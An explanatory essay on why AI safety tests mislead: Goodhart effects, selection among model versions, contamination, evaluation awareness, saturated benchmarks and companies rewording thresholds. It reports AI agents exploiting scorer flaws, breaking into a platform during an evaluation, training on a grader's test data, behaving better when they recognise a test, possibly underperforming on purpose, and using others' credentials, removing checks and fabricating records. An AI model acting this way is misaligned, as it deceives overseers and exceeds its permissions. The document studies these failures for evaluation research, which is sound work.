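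Freezing the test conditions is sensible for measuring a trend but a poor way to decide whether to clear a model. For that decision, a company could fix the procedure and let the settings change. It might promise to keep doubling the budget until a doubling adds less than two points, or until an attempt costs more than a plausible attacker would pay. In AISI's illustration, each doubling adds 5.4 points, so testing would continue to the cost limit and the company would have to treat the score as a minimum. Setting the limit in dollars also has the advantage of allowing more tokens as prices fall.

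A flexible procedure gives the company more room to choose convenient conditions, such as a weak harness that makes extra tokens useless. Outsiders could notice this more easily if the company also published the frozen result and the full curve of scores against budget. When elicitation improves, the company should also retest models it has already cleared. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public puzzle games almost tripled after the model's release, when OpenAI changed two settings.

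## How developers and models adapt to the test

Once a company specifies exactly what it will measure, its engineers know what to improve. The British economist Charles Goodhart described the resulting problem in a 1975 article on monetary policy. He observed that a statistical pattern tends to collapse once policymakers rely on it for control. For example, a central bank may notice that prices rise whenever the supply of a certain kind of money grows. If it then restricts that kind of money, banks and their customers may switch to another, and the pattern disappears.

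The American psychologist Donald Campbell made a similar point about social statistics in 1976. He wrote that the more people use a number to make social decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the process it is meant to monitor. One of his examples was school tests, which can be a good guide to what pupils have learned under ordinary teaching but lose that value when higher scores become the goal of teaching.

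The best-known wording of Goodhart's law, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from *‘Improving ratings’*, a 1997 paper by the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern about the growing scrutiny of British universities. Taken literally, it is too strong. Campbell's version, in which a measure becomes more distorted as the pressure on it grows, fits AI tests better, because a partly distorted score can still support a decision if the company knows roughly how distorted it is.

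### Four ways a score can mislead

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms behind the law: selection on noise, extreme values, interference with the cause, and deliberate gaming.

Anyone who picks the highest-scoring model picks partly for luck, even without bad intentions. A test's reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between models rather than chance. A model's true ability can be estimated by multiplying its score's distance from the average by the reliability. On a test with a reliability of 0.8, a model chosen for scoring 2 standard deviations above average has an expected true ability 1.6 standard deviations above average. If scores and abilities follow bell curves, the chance that its true ability is at least 2 standard deviations above average is about 16 percent. Similarly,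 a company that trains several versions of a model and releases the one with the best honesty score should expect it to be less honest than the score suggests.

A proxy can track the goal over the ordinary range of scores but stop tracking it at extreme values. Suppose human raters give higher marks to fuller answers. At first, training a model on their marks makes it more helpful, because short answers leave things out. With enough training, the model pads every answer, and its marks keep rising while its usefulness falls. Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that nobody can predict where this will start, and that developers therefore need a limit on how strongly they optimise general-purpose AI. Even if they are right, a company can still detect the problem afterwards by comparing the score with a measure closer to the goal, as METR did when it asked software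 maintainers to review code that had passed automatic tests.

Interference with the cause means changing a score without changing what used to produce it. A model that knows the limits of its knowledge will often express doubt, so a test might count phrases such as "I may be wrong" as a sign of good judgement. But a developer can train a model to use such phrases more often. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin point out in *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) that the model may still be poorly calibrated, meaning that its confidence doesn't match how often it is right.

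Deliberate gaming means exploiting a test to get a good score without doing what the test is meant to measure. A developer could train a model on the answers, or an AI agent could exploit a flaw in the scoring program. Gray Swan, a startup that tests AI models, measured how often agents exploit such flaws in 25 scenarios. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic models bypass evaluation systems less often* reports rates from 0.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8 percent for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Differences this large can make capability scores hard to compare unless evaluators notice the cheating.

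### What a cutoff adds

Unlike a ranking, which rewards every extra point, a cutoff rewards a developer only for moving a model across the line. Suppose a company must add costly safeguards to any model that scores 60 or more on a test of dangerous capability, and its engineers can lower a score by five points with a month's work. That work would save the cost of the safeguards for a model at 63, but would change nothing for a model at 85 or 40. The company therefore has most reason to work on models just above the line, and little reason to continue once they are below it. Under xAI's former limit on dishonesty, a company gained nothing by reducing the rate from 45 to 10 percent.

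Economists have observed this pattern in schools. The US No Child Left Behind law judged schools partly by how many pupils reached a set score. Neal and Schanzenbach's *Left Behind by Design* (2010) examines fifth-graders' results in Chicago after the law took effect in 2002 and after a similar local reform in 1996. Reading and mathematics scores rose noticeably among pupils in the middle of the achievement range, who could reach the set score with extra teaching. Scores did not rise among the weakest pupils, who had little chance of reaching it, and the evidence for the strongest was mixed.

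An AI company divides its engineers' time among risks. If its model is 3 points over the limit in cybersecurity and 25 points over in biology, the quickest way to reduce the number of limits it exceeds is to work on cybersecurity, even if the biological risk is worse.

If developers or models adapt to a threshold, unusually many scores may fall just on the permitted side, and outsiders can check for this. The dishonesty rates reported for two Grok models, 47 and 49 percent under a limit of 50, would fit that pattern, but a few results could easily fall there by chance. A convincing check would need dozens of models tested under the same conditions, and no single developer releases that many in a year.

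The same incentive has an advantage, because a cutoff gives developers less reason to push a score to an extreme than a leaderboard does. A company whose model must decline 98 percent of harmful requests has no reason to train it so hard that it also declines harmless ones, provided that it can reach 98 percent without exploiting the test. But if exploiting the test is the only easy way to pass, a cutoff encourages developers to do it.

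### Choosing the best of many versions

The clearest evidence of selection by developers comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site ranks models by these votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) reports that a few large companies tested many versions in private and published only the results they liked. Meta tested 27 versions before it released Llama 4.

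The researchers tried this themselves to see how much a company could gain. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 17 points apart, and two different versions of another, which scored 38 points apart. Chance alone can produce a larger gain when a company tests more versions. If 27 versions are equally good and each score has a standard error of 10 points, the best score will be about 20 points too high on average.

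The site's operators replied that their policy on private testing was public and that any developer could use it. They also objected that the study's simulations treated the versions as equally good and so counted real differences in quality as luck. This objection is fair, because a company choosing among 27 different versions is partly choosing a better model, and votes cast after release can correct a score that was initially too high by luck.

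The more the versions differ, the more of the winner's lead is real. Suppose a company tests 20 versions so similar that the reliability of the scores among them is only 0.2. The best will score about 1.9 standard deviations above their average, but its expected true advantage is 0.2 × 1.9, or less than 0.4 standard deviations. A test that separates models from different companies well may therefore be nearly useless for choosing between two versions of the same model.

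Even a real advantage on the test may be missing from the version released to users. Meta took second place on Chatbot Arena with an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick tuned for conversation. When the operators tested the version the public could download, it ranked 32nd.

A company can avoid the bias from luck with little extra work. It can use one set of questions to choose a version, then test that version once on new questions and compare only the second score with the cutoff. If it chooses another version because it dislikes the second score, it needs a third set of questions.

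### Test questions in the training data

Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, can raise a score without anyone intending it. Developers train models on huge amounts of text from the internet, where people discuss and republish popular tests.

Researchers can check whether training on test questions has inflated a model's scores by writing new questions of the same kind and seeing whether scores fall. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang and colleagues, 2024) did this for a popular set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy fell by up to 8 percent on the new problems, with clear signs of overfitting in several families of models but little in the leading ones. Good results on old questions can therefore reflect real skill even when the questions are public. However, OpenAI stopped recommending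 the coding test SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, partly because leading models had seen some of its problems in training.

Suppose a model has memorised the answers to a share c of the questions and solves a share s of the others. Its score is

c + (1 − c) × s.

If a model has memorised the answers to 20 percent of a test (c) and gets 45 percent of the remaining questions right (s), it scores 56 percent. On a test of dangerous capability with a cutoff of 50 percent, this would cause a false alarm. On a test of safe behaviour, a model that had memorised the approved replies would look safer than it is, and the company might miss a danger.

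A company can also use contamination as an excuse to dismiss a result it doesn't like. If its model crosses the cutoff, the company can say the model memorised the questions, and outsiders can't easily check this without access to the training data. The company should have to support that claim by showing that the model scores low on new questions of equal difficulty.

### Models that recognise tests

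Models can also adapt during the test. Researchers call a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested "evaluation awareness". This recognition sometimes appears in the model's written reasoning, but in other cases it can be detected only in the model's internal activity.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) describes how its o3 model increasingly recognized alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, during one experimental training run. The run used reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts at difficult tasks, and took place before safety training began. The share of alignment tests that the model identified as such in its reasoning rose from 2 to 20.6 percent, although the run included no training on such tests. The share of capability tests that it identified as alignment tests stayed at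 zero, so it had not simply begun to describe every task that way. OpenAI researchers first published this result in September 2025.

The broader habit of reasoning about how a task would be graded or monitored increased on both kinds of test, even where the total length of the reasoning stayed about the same. Agents may also act on their interest in the grader. In the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI agents broke into a platform for sharing AI models during an evaluation. METR's August 2026 investigation found that the attack seemed aimed mainly at understanding how the evaluation's scorer worked, not at stealing the answers.

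Later models recognise tests more often. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic reported how often recognition of a test shaped a concrete choice by the model. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, quotes these results:

| Model | Share of audit conversations in which recognition shaped a choice |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
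| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

Anthropic used tools that read the models' internal activity, so these figures include cases where the model wrote nothing about a test. They are not directly comparable with OpenAI's, which count only written statements. cheema objects that Anthropic does not explain which way the choices changed or by how much. Without that information, nobody can use the 43 percent to correct a safety score.

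OpenAI has reported a similar trend, saying that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra (quoted by thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*). Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the American level in a few months. Neo Research found evaluation awareness in models including Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, according to Constantin (2026) in *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests*.

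### How recognition changes the score

Recognition makes a model look safer if it behaves better when it thinks it is in a test. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1 percent of the situations that it takes for tests and 10 percent of those that it takes for real. In actual use it mistakes 10 percent of situations for tests, so it misbehaves 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 10, or 9.1 percent of the time. Its test result depends on how many tests it recognises:

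| Tests recognised | Misbehaviour in the test | Misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.5% | 9.1% |
| 80% | 2.8% | 9.1% |
| 95% | 1.5% | 9.1% |

With a 5 percent cutoff, the company would flag the model in the first row and clear it in the other two, although users would see the same behaviour in all three. A company comparing successive models would report steady progress in safety when the models had only become better at spotting tests.

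In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) put Claude Fable 5.2 in an environment that tempted it to cheat. The model took a forbidden shortcut in 34 percent of attempts, but in only 7 percent when the prompt began with a sentence identifying the environment as a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57 to 53 percent. peralice calls the work tentative because it took a couple of days and compared the two conditions in one environment. Still, it is a reason for caution about Fable 5.2's low rate of exploiting scorers in Gray Swan's scenarios, which UA.News gives as 4.1 percent. peralice also found that Fable 5.2 exploited an accidental scoring flaw in a coding task.

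Recognising a test can also make a model look less safe. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared how well six OpenAI models heeded warnings they came across during a long task, both in a safety test and in similar real situations. All six did worse in the test. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports gaps of 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, based on anonymised records from OpenAI's coding tool.

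The models' written reasoning mentioned a test in 57.0 to 83.7 percent of test cases, compared with 4.6 to 23.5 percent of real ones, but it often misidentified the test's purpose. The models succeeded 61.3 percent of the time when their reasoning correctly described the test as being about heeding warnings. They succeeded only 22.8 percent of the time when it described the test as being about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material, presumably because they treated the warning as a trick.

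Hsu and Arnesen then changed what they told the models. Saying that the agent was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Naming the correct goal raised the success rate substantially, and naming a wrong one lowered it. This experiment is stronger evidence than the comparison with real use, because that comparison matched test cases to real ones only approximately. The experiment may also help explain peralice's result, since the sentence added there mentioned agent behaviour and so hinted at the goal.

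A company therefore cannot assume that models always score as safer when they recognize a test, or correct for recognition by subtracting a standard amount. On this test, the six models would have looked less safe than they were, which leads to false alarms. A test whose purpose is obvious could easily make models look safer than they are. As models get better at guessing a test's purpose, more tests may be open to this second error.

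A model may score lower on a test of dangerous capability if it recognises the test. If it suspects a biology question is a safety test, it may refuse to answer, even though it would answer a user who seemed to be a real researcher. A model could also deliberately underperform if it expected a high score to bring restrictions. The evidence that recognition has a large effect is weaker for capability scores than for behaviour tests, and in the o3 training run the model never identified a capability test as an alignment test. But models are cleared when they score below the cutoff, so even a small drop could clear a model that would otherwise have scored just above it.

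### The argument that some gaming is inevitable

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, argue that better tests can reduce gaming but never remove it. In their model, an agent divides a fixed amount of effort among N qualities that its developer values, while the evaluation covers only K of them. If w is the true value of a quality and r is its reward in the evaluation, the agent gives it a weight of

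λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation covers it, and (1 − λ)w if it does not.

The number λ, between 0 and 1, measures how far the evaluation, rather than the developer's real goal, drives the agent's behaviour. The paper proves that whenever the evaluation leaves something out, the agent puts too little effort into the missing qualities and the overall result is worse than it could be.

Suppose an agent has 100 hours to divide between making code pass tests and making it easy to maintain. The developer values both equally (w = 1), the evaluation covers only the first (r = 1), and λ is 0.5. The agent's weights are then 1 and 0.5. If quality grows with the square root of the time spent, the agent spends 80 hours on passing tests and 20 on maintainability. An even split would be best, and the agent's choice lowers total value by about 5 percent. If λ is 0.1, the loss is only about 0.1 percent. The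 theorem implies that some distortion will occur, but a company also needs to know whether the distortion is large enough to affect a decision.

The second result concerns agents with many tools. It rests on the assumption that a fixed share of all pairs of tools creates a new quality to check, such as whether one tool's output suits the next. If every pair does, 10 tools give at least 55 qualities and 100 tools give at least 5,050. An evaluator who runs two checks per tool would cover at most 36 percent of the qualities in the first case and 4 percent in the second. The proof that coverage falls toward zero as tools are added is sound if the assumptions hold. But it counts every quality equally, and a few well-chosen checks might cover most of the harm.

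The paper also claims that gaming gets worse without limit as coverage shrinks, but this does not follow, because the proof relies on distortion always rising as coverage falls, which the first theorem does not establish. With the same weights and square-root rule as in the coding example, the share of value lost falls from about 5.7 percent with 10 tools to 1.7 percent with 100, because an evaluation that covers very little draws little effort away from everything else.

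The argument also doesn't show that a single score is worse than several. The paper objects that a single score lets an agent improve in only one direction and leaves everything else uncontrolled. But in the paper's model, the developer's goal is also one number, the weighted sum of all the qualities, and an agent that maximised it would do exactly what the developer wants. The outcome depends on whether the score includes the right qualities with the right weights.

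The paper explicitly presents its most alarming claims as conjectures. It suggests that above some level of capability, an agent will start putting effort into making its work harder to evaluate, and that more capable agents could then produce worse results for their developers. Both conjectures assume that evaluations cover less as agents become more capable, and the paper does not include complete proofs. Models increasingly recognize when they are being tested, which makes the assumption more plausible but does not show that such a capability threshold exists.

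### Secret questions, new questions and outside testers

Keeping the questions secret protects against contamination and makes it harder for engineers to train a model for the test. But a company that runs a secret test 30 times while choosing between versions can still pick one that scored well by luck, even if nobody reads the questions. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from judging whether the questions are good, though an evaluator can reduce this problem by publishing each set after replacing it. Neither measure prevents a model from distinguishing a test from ordinary use.

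Replacing the questions regularly limits how long anyone can prepare for them. Bogdan and de Valois-Franklin recommend going further by using a program to generate new scenarios and by adapting the questions to the model's answers. They offer no data on how well this works. Questions generated from a few templates also provide less information than one would expect from their number, as Qiu found with school mathematics problems.

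New questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the evaluator has to adjust the cutoff. To do this, the evaluator can give both editions of the test to the same group of models. If the models average 60 percent on the old edition and 54 percent on the new one, a cutoff of 60 on the old edition corresponds to about 54 on the new one. This works only if the models have not trained on the old edition. Otherwise, the evaluator would mistake memorised answers for easier questions.

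More realistic tests make it harder for models to recognize that they are being tested, but probably not for long. According to Infobae, OpenAI found that an environment convincing to one generation of models may look artificial to the next. Models can recognize even a simulation built from real conversations if the simulated tools return inconsistent results. In *How we measure alignment* (2026), OpenAI commits to measuring known risks with fixed tests, monitoring models in training and use, and searching for new failures with adversarial audits.

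OpenAI has therefore begun to track the gap between tests and real use directly. This tracking is a good check on common faults, but it comes too late for the first decision about a new model and cannot measure behaviour too rare to appear in the records. The adversarial audits, in which AI agents with a large computing budget search for ways to make a model misbehave, can look for rarer problems before release. Infobae reports that the audits caught models using other people's credentials, removing checks that blocked their progress and fabricating records. The failures they find are useful to engineers, but because the audits search for the worst cases, they do not give a rate that a company can compare with a cutoff.

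Outside testers can limit a company's freedom to choose which results count. They can fix the number of attempts, test the version that will go on sale and publish an unwelcome score. But they still depend on the company for access, and a model may recognise an outside test as easily as an internal one. When METR evaluated GPT-5, the model sometimes correctly inferred that it was being evaluated but named the wrong organisation as the test's author.

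In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI recommends that testers explain how they checked for exploited scorers and for refusals that hide what a model can do. Testers could also check whether the model recognises the test by running the same tasks with and without a sentence that reveals the test and its purpose. If the two scores fall on different sides of the cutoff, the company should not clear the model based on the better score. If the scores agree, the result is less informative, because a model that had already recognised the test would have no reason to behave differently when told about it.

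## What happens when models outgrow the test

A rule-out test can stop working even if nobody games it, because models eventually become good at everything it measures. Anthropic notes in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 that once a model reaches the cutoff, the test is no longer useful for ruling out the capability.

Suppose the invented company with the 100 laboratory questions thinks, before testing a new model, that there is a 10 percent chance the model is dangerous. A dangerous model would reach the cutoff of 60 about 99 percent of the time. The value of the test then depends on how often a harmless model of the same generation would also reach 60:

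| Chance that a harmless model crosses | Probability of danger after a score below 60 | Probability of danger after a crossing |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.1% | 69% |
| 50% | 0.2% | 18% |
| 95% | 2.2% | 10.4% |

In the first row, either result is informative. In the last row, the model will almost certainly cross the cutoff, so crossing it gives the company no grounds for clearance and little evidence of danger. A low score would still be reassuring, but hardly any model gets one.

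### Anthropic's threshold for AI research

Until February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to take over all the work of an entry-level researcher who works remotely. No test covered the whole job. Anthropic instead used a set of well-defined tasks and estimated how long many of them would take a human expert. Anthropic gives these results for Opus 4.6:

| Task | Mark to reach (estimated expert time) | Claude Opus 4.6 |
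|---|---|---|
| Speed up kernels, the small programs that do an AI system's heavy arithmetic | 100-fold; upper mark 300-fold (40 hours) | 427-fold |
| Speed up the training of a small language model | 4-fold (4–8 hours) | 34-fold |
| Train a simulated four-legged robot | 12 points (4 hours) | 22.0 points |
| Build software that improves a weaker model's results | 0.9 (8 hours) | 0.975 |
| Complete scaled-down research projects | 0.6 | 0.612 |
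| Forecast a time series, hard version | Error below 5.3 (40 hours) | 5.86, not reached |
| Write a compiler for an unfamiliar programming language, complex tests | 90% (40 hours) | 65.8%, not reached |

Many of these figures are the best of 30 attempts, a cautious choice for a test meant to rule out a capability. Anthropic concluded that most of its automated tests were saturated and no longer useful as evidence that the model was below the threshold.

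The 427-fold speed-up came from an experimental harness. In the standard harness, the best result was 190-fold, which was above the cutoff but below the older Claude Opus 4.5's 252-fold. Anthropic took the gap between the harnesses as a sign that its tools were limiting performance more than the model itself was. About two months later, the next model, Claude Mythos Preview, reached 399-fold in the standard harness. That result supports Anthropic's reading only loosely, but it shows how soon a new model nearly matched the earlier score without the experimental harness.

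A 300-fold kernel speed-up would take an expert about a working week, but it does not show that Opus 4.6 could do a week of a researcher's work. Speeding up a kernel is unusually well suited to a machine, because the goal is clear and the model can measure its progress at every step. Anthropic's staff reported that the model still struggled with ambiguous week-long projects and with understanding the organisation's priorities, and the tests covered neither. The tests measured skills that a researcher needs, but once the model had most of them, the open question was whether it also had the skills that the tests left out.

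Opus 4.6 also missed a lower milestone, although it had passed most of the tests for the higher threshold. The milestone covered software tasks that take two to eight hours, and Anthropic tested it with 45 hard problems from SWE-bench Verified. Opus 4.6 solved 21.2 of them on average, just short of the 22.5 required. Faulty problems may have lowered the score, since OpenAI found many in that benchmark, though Anthropic had tried to select only valid ones.

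Anthropic described the result as a "gray zone" because it was hard to cleanly rule out that Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold, and unclear how far below it the model was. It judged that the model had not crossed, relying mainly on a survey of 16 employees, and expected with high probability that models in the near future could. The blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, agreed with the release but wrote that the system for making such decisions "has broken down." METR's outside review, *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), also accepted the conclusion that the risk was very low. However, it considered Anthropic's evidence inadequate and based its own conclusion partly on METR's tests and on months of public use without credible reports of a field being automated. Evidence from public use is valuable but isn't available on the day of release.

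### The later system cards

By the time Anthropic published its system card for Mythos Preview in April 2026, it had replaced the threshold with one about doubling the pace of AI progress. It still ran the old tests, and Mythos Preview reached every 4-hour and 8-hour mark and two of the three 40-hour marks, missing only the one for the compiler. Anthropic reported these scores only to compare models and did not use them in its decision.

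Tasks without a maximum score, such as the speed-up tasks, remain useful for comparing models after they have all passed the cutoff. Anthropic stopped reporting the tasks with a maximum because recent models all scored about the same. But very high scores on open-ended tasks need careful checking. In the language-model task, Mythos Preview moved the work outside the timed part of the program. In the forecasting task, it found the grader's test data and trained on it. Anthropic excluded such attempts and had people check the top results.

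With the tests saturated, Anthropic relied on staff impressions and on the trend in a combined index of many benchmarks. Most of those benchmarks were also too easy for Mythos Preview, so the index gave only a rough estimate of its ability. Anthropic judged that the model had not crossed the new threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

Several later cards compare the new model with a stronger one that Anthropic had already assessed. Anthropic wrote in May that Claude Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier beyond Anthropic's most capable model, and in July that Claude Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5. Anthropic could not make this kind of comparison in the June card, which covered Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Instead, it judged that Mythos 5 remained well below Anthropic's human engineers in AI research and was improving at the expected rate, and said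 that METR's testing was consistent with this.

Comparing models in this way is sensible and saves work, but the conclusion is only as reliable as the assessment of the stronger model. If Anthropic was wrong about Fable 5, it was probably wrong about Opus 5 too. Comparison is riskier when each model is slightly better than the last, because many small gains can add up to crossing a threshold without any single comparison showing it. Anthropic gave this "frog-boiling effect" as a reason not to rely on one of its biology tests. In July, thezvi complained in *Claude Opus 5* that the autonomy tests were fully saturated and that he saw no sign of Anthropic fixing this.

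Saturation has spread to tests for other risks. In September, on a test of the ability to run influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with a threshold for harmful manipulation. Anthropic cautioned that the test appeared saturated.

### Biology

When Anthropic introduced the new version of its policy in February 2026, it wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly and easily. It could therefore "no longer make a strong argument that risks are low", but the tests did not support a strong argument that risks were high either. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". Slower studies, such as the laboratory trial with novices, had not resolved the ambiguity, partly because more powerful models were available by the time the studies finished.

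Scores had risen far by the time of Opus 4.6, which scored 48.3 percent on the virology test, where experts average 22.1 percent. It scored 60.3 percent on a set of questions about unusual biological engineering, while biology PhDs had scored 14 percent on a sample of them. It was also the first Claude model to reach the lower thresholds on all six tasks in a computational set. Anthropic said that a model that did badly on the engineering questions probably could not help design a new weapon, but that it was unclear where to set a passing score.

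Opus 4.6 had not outgrown one of the tests, because it could not reliably design DNA fragments that would both assemble correctly and get past DNA suppliers' screening. This result is useful evidence about one step but a weak basis for clearing the model, because the test does not cover the other ways an attacker might get help.

Faults in the tests may also explain some of the apparent progress. Two months after Opus 4.6 reached the thresholds on all six computational tasks, Anthropic dropped the tasks because of concerns about their instructions and scoring. Anthropic said the tasks had played only a very limited role in earlier assessments.

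### Acting as if the model had crossed

If a company can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it can add the safeguards anyway. Anthropic did this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protection against biological misuse. OpenAI did the same in July 2025 with ChatGPT agent, a system that could operate a computer for its user. OpenAI treated the agent as having High capability in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent would help a novice cause severe harm.

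OpenAI applied the same rule to Astra's hacking ability in August 2026, and on September 1 it announced that, after further tests, it believed Astra was at the Critical level. For hacking, the precaution covered a few weeks of uncertainty, but in biology the uncertainty has lasted much longer. Almost a year after first adding its safeguards, Anthropic still found it "hard to be confident" whether Mythos Preview had crossed the threshold for helping people with basic training make known weapons. A hacking test produces results within hours, whereas nobody can safely test whether a model helps someone build a biological weapon.

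The cost-of-error rule supports acting early whenever a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm. Acting early also removes a bad incentive, because a company that adds safeguards only after proving the danger benefits from not looking hard for it.

The rule works well as long as the company can afford the safeguards. Anthropic found it could introduce its 2025 safeguards at reasonable cost and kept them for later models. Once safeguards are in place, it matters less whether the next model has crossed the same threshold, and Anthropic says it may examine that question in less detail. But if the tests are saturated, the company cannot rule out danger for any later model either, so the rule makes the safeguards permanent. That is reasonable only if they are good enough for models that keep improving.

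One company may be unable to provide the safeguards that higher thresholds require. Anthropic cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, on protecting a model from theft by the most capable state hackers. RAND considers its highest level of security "currently not possible" and likely to require help from national security agencies. If a company's policy required that level whenever it could not rule out danger, the company would have to stop, break its promise or find a reason to say that the model had not crossed the threshold. The last option is the easiest, and a saturated test would provide little evidence against that claim.

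In February 2026, Anthropic partly avoided this problem for its AI research threshold. It decided that Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but Anthropic met the main requirements anyway, so the uncertain verdict made little practical difference. Its security was already at the required level, and it published a report for Opus 4.6 explaining how it had reduced the risk of a model pursuing its own goals.

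One company's precautions do little to persuade others. Anthropic had hoped that a model crossing a threshold would help convince governments and competitors to act, but concluded that its own uncertainty made for "a weak external case". Competitors can reply that the company has shown only that its tests are too easy.

### Building harder tests

Near the maximum score, even a large difference between models can become invisible. A common formula in educational testing gives the chance that a model solves a task as

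1 / (1 + e^−(a − d)),

where a is the model's ability and d is the task's difficulty. Suppose one model has an ability of 4 and another an ability of 5. On tasks with a difficulty of 0, they succeed 98.2 and 99.3 percent of the time, a difference of about half a task on a 50-task test. On tasks with a difficulty of 4.5, they succeed 38 and 62 percent of the time, a difference of 12 tasks.

Something like this happened with hacking ability in 2026. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* explains that people first compared OpenAI's GPT-5.5 with the April version of Mythos Preview on benchmarks that were close to saturated, which made it hard to see that Mythos Preview was much better at developing attacks. Newer and harder benchmarks revealed the gap. (Some of the confusion had another cause, as an earlier version of Mythos Preview really was about as good as GPT-5.5.)

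A harder test therefore restores the information a saturated one has lost, but it may not last long. OpenAI released the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified in August 2024 and stopped recommending it 18 months later, in February 2026. The replacement it recommended, SWE-bench Pro, lasted five months. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of FrontierMath in July 2025, the best model solved about 5 percent of the problems. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated 14 months later, in September 2026, after a revision that corrected many faulty problems. No leading model scored above 1 percent on the puzzle games of ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out in March 2026. Six months later, GPT-6 Astra scored close to the maximum in one of two harnesses.

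These examples suggest that tests are losing their usefulness faster, but they are few and varied. The two coding benchmarks lost their value largely because of faulty tasks, and models still had room to improve on ARC-AGI-3 in its standard harness. How long a test stays useful also depends on how hard it was initially.

A short life is a particular problem for tests of dangerous capability, which take longer to build than puzzles. Someone has to recruit experts, check that the tasks relate to the threat and measure how well people do on them. If a test takes nine months to build and lasts 18, the company can start building its replacement halfway through that period. If each test lasts only six months, the company always needs to have one or two replacements in development.

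Comparing models with a wide range of people can make a test last longer. Anthropic tested Mythos Preview on an unpublished biological sequence design task from Dyno Therapeutics, a gene therapy company that had tried it on 57 specialists since 2018. The test had two thresholds, the 75th percentile of the specialists and the best human result. Mythos Preview passed the first and missed the second, so the test could still distinguish it from a better model. But Anthropic describes the skill as necessary but not sufficient for designing a dangerous sequence. The task is therefore another rule-out test, and it will no longer help clear models once they routinely beat the best specialist.

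### Rewriting the threshold

A company can also conclude that the threshold itself was wrong. Anthropic's first policy, in 2023, named placeholder tasks for testing whether a model could work autonomously. Anthropic later switched to tasks it thought were a better test of whether a model could do work that takes an expert two to eight hours. In October 2024, it disclosed that it had made the switch without first amending the policy, although an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring an amendment.

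In the LessWrong discussion of *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, readers disputed whether Anthropic was giving up on specifying its tests in advance. One objected that employees could now design tests as they went along and leave the decision to a chief executive with a strong incentive to release the model. Another replied that the old policy had not specified any test in full or promised to design the tests before training a model. As this reader understood it, the chief executive would only approve or reject a report arguing that the model was below the threshold. The reply is fair about the old policy, but the concern remains, because a company that chooses its tests after seeing the model can choose ones that the model will fail.

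In February 2026, Anthropic replaced its threshold for automating an entry-level researcher, just as models were approaching it. One new threshold was higher, requiring AI to replace all of Anthropic's researchers at competitive cost or to double the pace of progress. Another, for models with the access and independence to do serious sabotage, was lower, and Anthropic believed several past models would already meet it. The revision therefore relaxed one requirement and tightened another.

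The clearest case is Anthropic's threshold for new kinds of biological and chemical weapons. From February, a model met the threshold if it could "significantly help" threat actors, such as expert teams with moderate resources, make weapons far more destructive than past catastrophes like COVID-19. In April, Anthropic acknowledged that on "a very literal reading", Mythos Preview and many other models already met this description, because they made such teams more productive in general. It said it had meant much greater help, comparable to continuous access to a world-leading expert, and that it would probably revise the text.

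Experts rated the model's help from 0 to 4, with 4 meaning insights that few specialists could provide. In Anthropic's reading, a rating of 4 from at least a third of the experts, and no fewer than three, would be a meaningful signal that the model might have the capability. The median rating for Mythos Preview was 2, and nobody gave a 4.

The revision took effect on May 26. Anthropic said it was meant "to better track the threat model of concern". According to *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, a record from ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms, a model now meets the threshold only if it can stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. ConductAtlas adds that Anthropic calls the change a clarification.

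In June, Anthropic judged that Mythos 5 had not crossed the reworded threshold, though the case was much less clear than for earlier models. It also wrote that without safeguards the model could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". That is very close to the old wording, under which Anthropic would have found it very hard to explain why the model had not crossed the threshold.

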